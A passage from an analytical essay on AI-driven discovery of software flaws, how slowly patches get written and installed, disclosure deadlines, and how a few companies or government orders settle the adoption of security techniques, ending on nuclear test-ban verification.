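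The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* confuses these two searches, saying that the 10,000 flaws were in open-source projects and that only 97 had patches. The 10,000 were in the partners' software, and the 97 patches were for open-source flaws of every severity. Anthropic gave no such stage-by-stage count for its partners. At least one of them kept up with patching, since Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

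For the open-source scan, Anthropic published a count for each stage in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it on 2 November:

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
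| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

### Who checks the findings

Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce suspected flaws, judge how serious they are and write reports on the real ones. Between the two counts, these firms reviewed about 27 findings a day while Anthropic's models added about 91. By November, some 31,600 findings lacked an outside review, though Anthropic had sent a few thousand of those straight to maintainers.

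The firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes flaws that were already known and flaws that the maintainers will not fix. The model also tends to overrate severity. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the flaws it rated high or critical and found that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were that serious.

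In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans the code of open-source projects that sign up. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The service avoids this bottleneck by sending unreviewed findings to the maintainers, who must check them. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 97 findings, in which 85 met the criteria, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

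Maintainers can be harder to convince. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, signed up and received 45 reports of security flaws on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), one of the developers, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they agreed five were security flaws, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

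About nine in ten of the reports identified something worth fixing, but only five of the 45 identified a security flaw by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they label problems as vulnerabilities much too readily. Many described problems that no user had ever encountered. His team had to work through all 45 reports to find the five security flaws, and he may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

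### Who writes the fix

The team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites rely on, now receives about 70 security reports a month, up from about nine (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Maintainers were already busy, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that people should report curl's low- and medium-severity flaws in public, keeping only serious ones private. He hoped outsiders would help with the work. Attackers can read public reports too, but the team accepted that risk because it was so overloaded. Some people had urged him to ignore AI-written reports. He refused, explaining in *ignore the slop* (2026) that these reports are typically accurate and that ignoring real flaws would leave curl's users vulnerable.

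AI can write some of the fixes. Several of the reports to curl came with a proposed patch, and a few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. Two weeks after the reports arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks on average to patch. This average understates the problem because it excludes flaws that nobody has patched yet. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws Anthropic had already reported, even if it reported no more. But not every reported flaw will need a patch, and Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers released without announcing them.

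Companies have been much faster with their own code. Customers of another Anthropic product, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. They used a less capable model than Mythos, so a better model does not explain their speed. A company can order its employees to fix a flaw and install the patch, but nobody can order a volunteer to do so.

Some open-source projects have no maintainer. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat says of these in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), "There's no one you can call". Red Hat and IBM have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. Chainguard, a smaller security company, has committed $50 million and 100 engineers, and hopes to act as a maintainer of last resort.

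### Doubts about the numbers

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about the May figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written on 8 June, he found it strange that so few of the flaws had patches, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that Schneier could not know this without the data he was asking for.

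Anthropic had already offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and maintainers were still within the 90 days Anthropic normally allowed before publishing a flaw. Some patches had probably gone unnoticed, and maintainers were overloaded.

Lack of time was a good explanation for the unpatched reports in May, but it is weaker now. By 2 November, all 1,596 reports counted in May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, about 60 percent of the reports would still have no known patch. Some of the unpatched reports were probably duplicates or mistakes that Anthropic later removed from its totals, but maintainers appear to have left many others unpatched for longer than the usual deadline.

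Anthropic's public ledger lists individual findings, with most details kept secret until a deadline passes. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and counted only 217 entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. He called this "a staggering failure".

His count is about a third of Anthropic's own total of 629. Anthropic had not replied to questions when Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported the criticism. The ledger probably understates the number of fixes, because Garrity has separately traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. He also seems to misread the roughly 1,650 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Anthropic uses that label when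 two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, which suggests that the total of 37,966 contains a good deal of repetition.

But even on Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the flaws it had reported to them. Anthropic also warns that it counts released patches, which users may not have installed.

### Releasing a patch informs attackers

An attacker can learn where a flaw was by comparing the program before and after the patch. This used to take skill and time. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google has found a server holding tools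 built to find flaws and turn them into attacks.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now assumes that attackers can immediately turn a patch into an attack, an assumption it calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". The team used to give a company 90 days to fix a flaw and another 30 for the patch to spread before publishing the details. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), it has dropped the extra 30 days and will shorten the 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

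Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces a similar change. From January 2027, the company will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, because when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It will allow more time for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. The deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

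If attackers are likely to find a flaw anyway, keeping it secret for months protects users less than it used to. But a shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. Otherwise, attackers get the details of an unrepaired flaw. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says that maintainers may eventually "burn out and give up".

### How quickly people install patches

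The best early measurements come from Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers announced it and released a fix on 7 April 2014. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) estimated that between 24 and 55 percent of popular secure websites had been vulnerable. It found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw before the announcement, but the first attempts came within a day.

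Within 48 hours, none of the 100 most popular sites was vulnerable. Among the million most popular, 11 percent of sites that used encryption were still vulnerable after two days, and about 3 percent after almost two months. Operators who installed the patch also needed to replace their site's encryption key and certificate, because attackers might already have stolen the key. Only about 10 percent of vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following weeks, and 14 percent of those kept the same key, so the new certificate gave them no protection if that key had been stolen.

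About three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric's team tested whether warning operators would lead more of them to patch. The team looked up contact addresses for the operators of roughly 150,000 devices that were still vulnerable, then emailed one group of operators at once and the other nine days later. Before the second group received its email, about 40 percent of the operators in the first had begun patching, compared with 27 percent in the second. The email increased patching by almost half, even though newspapers around the world had already covered the flaw, but most of the operators who were warned had not begun patching by then.

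More recent data on ordinary companies is less encouraging. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers. Organisations took about 55 days to fix half of them after a patch became available, and about 8 percent were still open after a year. Scans for such flaws appeared across the internet in a median of five days. Verizon's 2025 edition examined flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as devices that let employees connect from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54 percent of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days.

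These figures come from before Mythos. Hellekson said this year that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, and that, by some measures, attackers now use flaws seven days before anyone else knows about them. His company, Red Hat, sells help with patching, so it benefits from alarm about delays, but his figure for patching time is close to Verizon's.

If attackers need only a few days, moderately faster patching does little to prevent the first attacks. Suppose half of the organisations still exposed install a patch every 55 days. On the fifth day, 94 percent are still exposed. If they patched twice as fast, 88 percent would be. Faster patching protects many more organisations from attacks in later months, but for most to escape an attack on the fifth day, they would have to install the patch within hours or days.

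### WannaCry

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency had built a tool to exploit the flaw. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using the same method to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them.

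WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The service's central technology body had sent warnings in March and April to install the patch. Most of the service's infected computers ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for 59 days. Microsoft released a free patch for versions of Windows it no longer supported, such as XP, only after the attack began.

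Hutchins, the researcher who now worries about maintainers, stopped most of the damage from WannaCry on the first day. He noticed that the program tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and he registered the address. The program turned out to shut itself down if it got an answer. This protected users without their having to do anything, but it worked only because the attackers had made a mistake.

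His discovery left unpatched computers vulnerable. On 27 June, attackers released NotPetya, a more destructive program that used the same flaw as one of several ways to spread. By then, the patch was more than three months old and WannaCry had publicized it widely.

### MD5 and Flame

The same delay followed a mathematical discovery about MD5, a hash function that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Software companies sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so if an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint, a signature on the harmless file will also be valid for the malicious one.

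In August 2004, the Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues showed how to make such pairs for MD5. Their early examples were not very useful to criminals, because an attacker had little control over the files' contents. In 2007, Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger found a way around this limit. In December 2008, Stevens and others used 200 PlayStation 3 game consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. They made it harmless because they only wanted to show that the attack was possible. The company whose certificates they had exploited stopped using MD5 for them almost immediately, and an official US security centre advised everyone to avoid MD5.

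But one of Microsoft's own licensing services kept issuing certificates signed with MD5. In May 2012, researchers announced that they had found Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had exploited the licensing service to forge a certificate that made their code appear to come from Microsoft. Flame could then spread to other computers on a local network as a fake Windows update. Microsoft withdrew the certificates in early June, nearly eight years after Wang's announcement.

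Anyone could check Wang's examples in seconds, so experts didn't need to be persuaded that her result was correct. Better hash functions already existed and were free. But each organisation still had to find every place where it used MD5, and a large and skilled company missed one, which was all the attackers needed.

Even so, Flame's makers could not use the 2004 result straight away. Stevens later worked out that they had used an unpublished version of the attack, which must have taken real mathematical skill. The need for that skill gave defenders several years to act. AI that can do the mathematics, or turn a patch into an attack within hours, would shorten that time.

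### When finding more flaws helps

Once a flaw is published, one attacker can write a program that exploits it and use the program against thousands of organisations, or sell it to other attackers. Each of those organisations must decide to install the patch, and many first test whether it will break something else. In the earlier model's terms, writing the attack is a best-shot problem, while protecting every organisation requires all of them to act.

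In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that finding and publishing a flaw may do more harm than good if attackers are unlikely to discover it themselves.

A simple comparison shows what the answer depends on. Let *q* be the chance that attackers would find a flaw by themselves before any defender did, and suppose they could then attack every organisation that runs the program. Let *r* be the chance that attackers exploit the flaw if defenders find it first and release a patch, and let *u* be the share of organisations that have not installed the patch by then. Finding the flaw reduces the expected number of victims if

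q > r × u

Suppose 10,000 organisations run the program, *q* is 10 percent, *r* is 50 percent and *u* is 30 percent. The expected number of victims is 1,000 if defenders do not look for the flaw and 1,500 if they find it and release a patch, so looking makes things worse. If *q* rises to 50 percent because attackers have better AI, not looking leads to 5,000 expected victims, and looking becomes much better. If *q* stays at 10 percent but only 5 percent of organisations are slow to install the patch, releasing it leads to 250 expected victims, so looking is again the better choice.

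Garrity's data suggests that *r* is usually very low. He traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. If that rate were typical, it would be worth finding a flaw that attackers had even a 0.5 percent chance of discovering, however slowly people installed patches. But many of these flaws are recent, some attacks go unnoticed, and attackers concentrate on the flaws that would do the most damage. For a flaw like the one WannaCry used, *r* is close to 1.

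The comparison also leaves out maintainers' time. If they spend a week on trivial reports, they have less time for a dangerous one, so a scan that finds a hundred minor flaws could leave users worse off even if attackers never exploit any of them.

Better AI will probably raise both *q* and *r*, since it helps attackers find flaws and exploit patches. Defenders have the most control over *u*. *u* is zero if a company finds a flaw before releasing the program, because nobody is running the faulty version. It can fall to zero within hours if the company runs the program only on its own servers, and it is low for browsers and phones that install updates automatically. In these cases, faster discovery clearly favours defence.

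Finding flaws faster helps much less with a hospital scanner that the hospital is not allowed to alter without the manufacturer's approval, or a cheap camera whose maker has gone out of business. If nobody will ever write or install a patch, publishing the flaw mainly helps attackers, although an owner who hears about it can still disconnect the device. Programmers could use AI to rewrite the faulty code altogether, but owners would still have to install the new version.

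An AI without models of humans could do well at finding flaws, and perhaps at repairing them, because much of this work requires knowing a lot about code and little about people. But it could not get a hospital's managers to approve an hour of downtime, and if it found ten times as many flaws, they would have ten times as many patches to approve.

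## When a few decisions settle adoption for everyone

The maker of a browser that updates itself can change the software on a billion devices within days, while a hospital may take weeks to approve a patch. Such a maker is a chokepoint, meaning a firm or body whose single decision changes what many users run. Several security techniques have spread across the internet this way, though no law required them and most users never knew they had adopted them.

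### Encryption that nobody had to choose

HTTPS encrypts web traffic, so someone on the same network cannot read or alter a page on its way to the browser. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 30 to 45 percent of pages opened in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS in 2015. The share had passed half by November 2016, according to Google's *Here's to more HTTPS on the web!* (2016). It reached 95 to 99 percent around 2020.

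Much of this came from a few organisations. A site needs a certificate, a signed file showing that it is the site it claims to be, and certificates used to cost money and take some skill to install. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that opened to the public in December 2015, gave them away and automated the installation. Browser makers could not install certificates on other people's sites, but around the same time they began to mark unencrypted pages as "Not secure", which made it embarrassing not to have one. The two changes came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed. Chrome's security team says it wants to make it safe to click on links, and Google's business also depends on people trusting the web. Website owners did the work, with almost no burden on visitors.

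Growth in HTTPS use then stopped just short of completion. Thompson and colleagues write that many of the remaining organisations could switch fairly easily but had never given it any attention. An attacker needs only one unencrypted page to send a visitor somewhere malicious, so Google announced that from October 2026 Chrome would ask permission before opening an unfamiliar public site without HTTPS. When Google tried this on a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Even Google had to wait until most sites had switched, because in 2015 the same warnings would have interrupted people constantly, and many would probably have turned them off or changed browser.

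WhatsApp could act sooner because it supplied the software at both ends of every conversation. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, not the company that carries it. Open Whisper Systems, a small software group, had designed the Signal Protocol to do this and worked with WhatsApp to build it into the app. The group's founder announced on 5 April 2016 that every version now had the protocol, including those for old Nokia and BlackBerry phones (moxie0, 2016, *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete*). WhatsApp (2016) reported more than a billion users. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, hundreds of millions of people were using end-to-end encryption for the first time.

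WhatsApp users only had to install the latest version to get encryption. Jan Koum, one of WhatsApp's founders, said his motive was personal, as he had grown up in the Soviet Union, where people could not speak freely. DW's *WhatsApp' rolls out encryption plans* (2016) reported that the police were unhappy, but WhatsApp did not need their agreement. The app had 2 billion users by February 2020, according to Meta's *Two Billion Users* (2020), and more than 3 billion in May 2025, according to Nairametrics (2025). Most of the later users probably joined because their friends were there, and the encryption came with the app. A drawback of this concentration is that a government that wants to read the messages needs to pressure only one company.

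Web traffic is going through a similar change to protect it from quantum computers. In key exchange, a browser and a server agree on a secret key. A spy who records today's traffic might decrypt it years from now with a quantum computer, so a key exchange method that resists quantum computers is useful before one exists. Cloudflare, which delivers pages for many websites, has turned on this post-quantum key exchange for every site it serves, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*. The browser must support it too, and browser makers have added it in ordinary updates.

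InfoQ (2025) reported that post-quantum encryption protected 29 percent of the human-generated web traffic on Cloudflare's network at the start of 2025. Cloudflare put the share at 52 percent by the end of that year. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which also counts automated traffic, gives a rise from 32 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 57 percent a year later. Users notice nothing, and Cloudflare, which sells security, gains a reputation for adopting the encryption early. NIST standardised the technique, but no government had to make Cloudflare or the browser makers use it.

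These figures cover the easier part of the job. The link between Cloudflare and a customer's own server may still use the old method, although Cloudflare tests those servers and prefers a post-quantum connection where it can, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS238*. Websites also need new digital signatures to prove their identity. Cloudflare's target for full post-quantum security is 2029, according to its *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*. Old equipment and internal business systems have no central provider like Cloudflare that can switch them over.

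### Safer code inside Android

Programs written in C and C++ can accidentally read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and attackers can often use such mistakes to take control. Languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent nearly all of them. Around 2019, Google's Android team began to favour these languages for new code and left most of the old code alone. Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, give the results:

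| Year | Memory-safety flaws | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from part of the year) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | below 20% |

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, so the size of the fall is surprising. Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix those in old code. If a flaw lasts λ years on average, the share of flaws remaining after *t* years is

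e^(−t/λ)

If flaws have an average lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years, which is about what Google has seen in its own software, 13.5 percent of them remain after five years, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A wider study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, which reduce that ratio to 3.4. In both cases, once programmers stop adding flaws of this kind, the existing ones slowly disappear without anyone rewriting the whole system.

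Phone owners did not have to give up anything. Google's programmers had to learn Rust, but the time they have saved since seems to have made up for it. Vander Stoep reports that the programmers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and that reviewing Rust takes about 25 percent less time.

Google was measuring its own product, and in 2022 it conceded that correlation does not necessarily mean causation. It had also improved its testing tools, though it said other projects using the same tools had not seen a similar change. The total number of reported flaws stayed at about 20 a month until 2022, so at first Android's flaws became less dangerous but not less numerous. That change still matters a good deal, because memory-safety flaws made up 86 percent of critical flaws in 2022.

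### Techniques that no single firm could switch on

Some internet protections are at least as old as these but have spread much less. DNSSEC protects the domain name system, which translates a site's name into the numerical address of a server. The owner of the name adds a digital signature, and a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, checks it. By the mid-2020s, resolvers were checking signatures for roughly a third of internet users, but only about one in twenty .com names had a signature.

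Checking DNSSEC signatures is somewhat centralized, because Google and Cloudflare run resolvers for very many people, but signing depends on millions of domain owners and the companies that manage their names. An owner gains little by signing, because HTTPS already exposes most impostors and browsers don't warn people about unsigned names. A mistake in the signature can also make the site unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks it. DNSSEC therefore has the problem that Ozment and Schechter described, in which early adopters take on the effort and risk before there is much benefit.

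Networks have even less incentive to follow BCP 38, a recommendation that internet engineers published in 2000. Every packet carries a return address, which the sender can forge. An attacker can send requests to thousands of servers with a victim's address on them, and the replies flood the victim. A network can prevent its customers from doing this by dropping outgoing packets whose return address isn't one of its own. But the network has to pay for the filter and risks blocking legitimate traffic, while the filter protects people on other networks. In volunteers' tests in recent years, roughly a fifth to a quarter of networks still let forged packets out. Networks whose users volunteer for such tests may well be more careful than most, so the real share could be higher, and attackers can use any network that doesn't filter.

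Routing security has done better. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert traffic around the world. In 2008, a Pakistani company trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took it offline in much of the world. With route-origin validation, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce it, and other networks reject announcements that conflict with the record. Since 2024, more than half of the routes for IPv4, the older and still widespread type of internet address, have had such a record.

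Most of the largest carriers now reject conflicting announcements. Because small networks depend on these carriers to reach everyone else, a false announcement spreads much less far, even if thousands of small networks check nothing. An attacker can still get around the check by claiming to be one step along a path to the rightful network.

### A government order to patch

A government can also order the organisations it controls to adopt a technique. In November 2021, CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, listed flaws that attackers had already used and ordered federal civilian agencies to fix them. CISA's *BOD 22-01* set a default deadline of two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones. CISA granted no waivers, and agencies had to disconnect anything they could not fix in time. They also had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline,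 according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

The best evidence that the order worked is CISA's own comparison, reported by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*. At federal agencies, the share of listed flaws that stayed open for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent. It fell by 31 percent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning service but didn't have to follow the order. If agencies would have improved by the same 31 percent without the order, then for every 100 long-open flaws they started with, they would have had 69 left instead of 28. The order would then have removed about 59 percent of the flaws that would otherwise have remained. But the two groups differ in money, staff and equipment, and CISA had an interest in showing that its order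 succeeded.

Edwards (2024), of the security-ratings company Bitsight, which scans the internet to rate organisations' security, provides an outside check in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*. He found that federal agencies repaired 63 percent more of the listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, an average difference of only about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies repaired 53.6 percent on time, compared with 34.2 percent for other organisations.

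Edwards's comparison has several limits. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the listed flaws, and nearly all of those were on machines that face the internet. Edwards also compared different organisations rather than the same ones before and after the order, so federal agencies may already have been faster. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the agencies had been under similar orders since 2015, when CISA's predecessor found that they sometimes took 200 to 300 days to repair a flaw.

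Edwards also found that organisations overall took a median of 174 days to repair a listed flaw and 621 days to repair an unlisted one. The list explains only part of this gap, because nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws were critical, compared with 30 percent of the others. Among flaws of medium severity, listing made almost no difference. *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) notes that little data yet exists on what such mandates have changed.

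The order probably made agencies fix flaws faster, but not fast enough to stop the quickest attacks. By CISA's figures, half of the flaws that attackers ever exploit come under attack within two days of disclosure. From the spring of 2022, CISA mostly gave agencies three weeks to fix a flaw, according to Edwards.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced the order with BOD 26-04. According to Executive Gov, an agency's repair deadline now depends on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. Less dangerous flaws can wait. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that official policy now leaves some known flaws in government systems without a fixed repair date. This is a reasonable way to ration scarce staff now that AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them, but it also shows that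 ordering repairs does not give agencies the staff to make them.

The new order will also affect some private companies. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, has made its matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A cloud company that wants federal customers must therefore follow them, and its other customers may benefit from the same fixes.

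### Chokepoints in AI

Chokepoints help partly because they reduce the number of people who have to agree. In the earlier example, ten developers who each had a 90 percent chance of adopting a technique had only a 35 percent chance of all adopting it. If all ten rented their computers from three cloud companies that could build the technique into the computers, and each company had a 90 percent chance of doing so, the chance of reaching all ten developers would be 73 percent. If all ten used chips from a single designer that could build it in, the chance would be 90 percent.

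AI is concentrated enough that a few companies' decisions can affect most users. A few companies train the most capable models. Most people use those models on the companies' own servers, so a change there reaches every user without anyone having to install an update. Nvidia designs most of the chips for training large models, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the world's rented computing power.

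These companies would have good reasons to adopt some of what an AI without human models might produce. Android's team didn't rewrite its old C++ code because doing so by hand would have been a huge job. Suppose an AI could translate such code into Rust and prove that the new version behaves like the old one except where the old one misused memory. The old program would supply most of the specification, so the AI would need to know very little about people. Google could then make billions of phones safer with one decision, and cloud companies could do the same for the software that isolates their customers from one another. AI developers might use similar code to make their models harder to steal.

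The comparison with WhatsApp is weaker for measures that restrict what people can do with AI. WhatsApp's encryption protected its users, and people who chose another app mainly put their own messages at risk. But if one developer stops its model from helping to design a weapon, anyone who wants that help will look for a model without the restriction. BCP 38 is a closer comparison, because the networks that filter out traffic with forged addresses bear the expense, while attackers use networks that don't filter.

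Openly released models make such restrictions harder to maintain. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and train it to ignore its safeguards. The developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas WhatsApp can stop supporting an old version of its app. Chip makers and cloud companies would still have some control over training the largest models, which takes thousands of chips, but much less over someone who runs a finished model on a few machines of their own.

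A company's decision may also have little effect in some countries. China blocks WhatsApp, so the app's switch to end-to-end encryption in 2016 did little for most people there. If an American company built chips that reported large training runs, a rival government might reasonably suspect that they also sent other information to Washington, which would give it another reason to fund its own chips. Adoption would then depend on one more decision-maker for each government that succeeded.

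The drawbacks of adopting a safety technique may be an even bigger obstacle. Google found that Rust made its programmers faster, and post-quantum key exchange slows web pages too little for most people to notice. But a company whose safety technique made its AI model 20 percent slower would probably lose some customers to competitors. Google's long wait before turning on Chrome's warnings suggests that even a dominant company takes this risk seriously.

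A government could remove some of that risk by requiring every competitor to use the same technique. The American patching order suggests that such a rule would help, though probably less than its supporters hope. CISA was giving orders to agencies of its own government, and it could often detect an unpatched server from outside. An AI regulator would have to oversee private companies, some of them abroad, and would find it harder to check whether a developer was using a safety technique on every model.

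Political adoption is therefore often unnecessary, particularly when a technique is cheap and protects the customers of the company that installs it. When the technique costs more or mainly protects other people, companies are less likely to install it unless a government requires or pays for it. But someone always has to adopt the technique. The Signal Protocol reached a billion people without a law requiring it, but only after WhatsApp agreed to use it and engineers spent about a year building it into the app.

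## Breakthroughs that change what governments will agree to

Technical research can also influence whether a government requires a technique. A legislator who wants chip makers to track their products, or a diplomat who wants a rival to stop testing bombs, has to explain how anyone could do it or check it. That is easier if a working method already exists.

### Governance demands

Critch, who later proposed pivotal processes, described this mechanism in a 2020 post that ranked areas of AI research. He uses "governance demands" to mean social and political pressures on a technology, such as demands that AI be fair or that it not lead to human extinction. He thinks the most important thing computer scientists can do for humanity's survival is to anticipate, legitimise and fulfil such demands.

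Researchers anticipate a demand by working out what people will want from AI in ten to thirty years. They legitimise it by publishing methods that could meet it, since lawmakers and professional bodies seldom require what looks impossible. Companies then fulfil the demand by using the methods. A large company can easily claim that nobody could comply while the methods are still ten years away, but fewer people will believe it once the methods exist, especially after a competitor has complied. Critch insists that researchers describe their methods truthfully, because exaggeration would lead people to distrust such claims.

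Human-model-free AI could help to invent the methods. Anticipating the demand means predicting politics, so people would have to do that part.

One commenter objected that Critch seemed to treat governance demands as good in general. Established companies often shape rules to keep out competitors, and people sometimes regulate activities that they don't understand and don't want to allow. Research that makes such a demand feasible helps bring about a bad law. Critch, who had praised the European Union's data protection law, replied that he valued it mainly because it got governments to start deciding how companies' systems may reason about people. He agreed that researchers should legitimise only demands that deserve it. But once researchers publish a method, they can't choose who uses it. A method for shutting down smuggled chips would also let a government shut down an ally's data centre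 during a trade dispute.

Even a perfect method affects only part of a government's decision. Let B be the benefit the government expects if everyone keeps to an agreement, and H the harm it would expect from a rival's cheating if nobody could detect it. Let *d* be the chance of detecting the cheating in time to respond, and C the cost of complying, including any secrets that inspectors might learn. The government gains from the agreement if

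B > (1 − d) × H + C

Suppose B is 3, H is 10 and C is 1. If *d* is 50 percent, the right-hand side is 6, and the government stays out. A better detection method that raises *d* to 90 percent lowers the right-hand side to 2, and the government joins. A frightening accident could also lead the government to join, with *d* still at 50 percent, if it raised B to 7. But if B is only 0.5, the government stays out even with perfect detection, because the burden of compliance, C, is greater than B.

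### Detecting nuclear tests

Governments have argued over how to verify a nuclear test ban since the 1950s. Fallout from atmospheric tests frightened people around the world, particularly after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they favoured a ban, but the Americans would not accept one they couldn't verify.

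In the summer of 1958, scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out how well a monitoring network could detect nuclear tests. They concluded that 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground tests were the main difficulty, because some 20 to 100 earthquakes each year would look like explosions of about that size, and inspectors would have to visit the sites to be sure.

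The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and suspend American tests. Talks began that October, and the three countries that then had nuclear weapons soon stopped testing for almost three years. This fits Critch's mechanism well, because the scientists' joint finding gave the governments something definite to negotiate about.

More research then made a ban look less feasible. American underground tests in October 1958 produced weaker seismic signals than the Geneva scientists had assumed, so observers would confuse more earthquakes with explosions. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity might shake the ground 300 times less. Digging such a cavity in secret would be hard, but opponents of a ban now had a respectable technical objection.

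By early 1963, the dispute had narrowed to the number of inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, having once asked for 20, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Suppose inspectors chose at random among 100 unexplained seismic events a year. Seven inspections would give them a 7 percent chance of visiting the site of a single secret test. If better seismometers reduced the unexplained events to 20, three inspections would give them a 15 percent chance. If a country hid five tests among those 20 events, the inspectors would have about a 60 percent chance of visiting at least one of the test sites.

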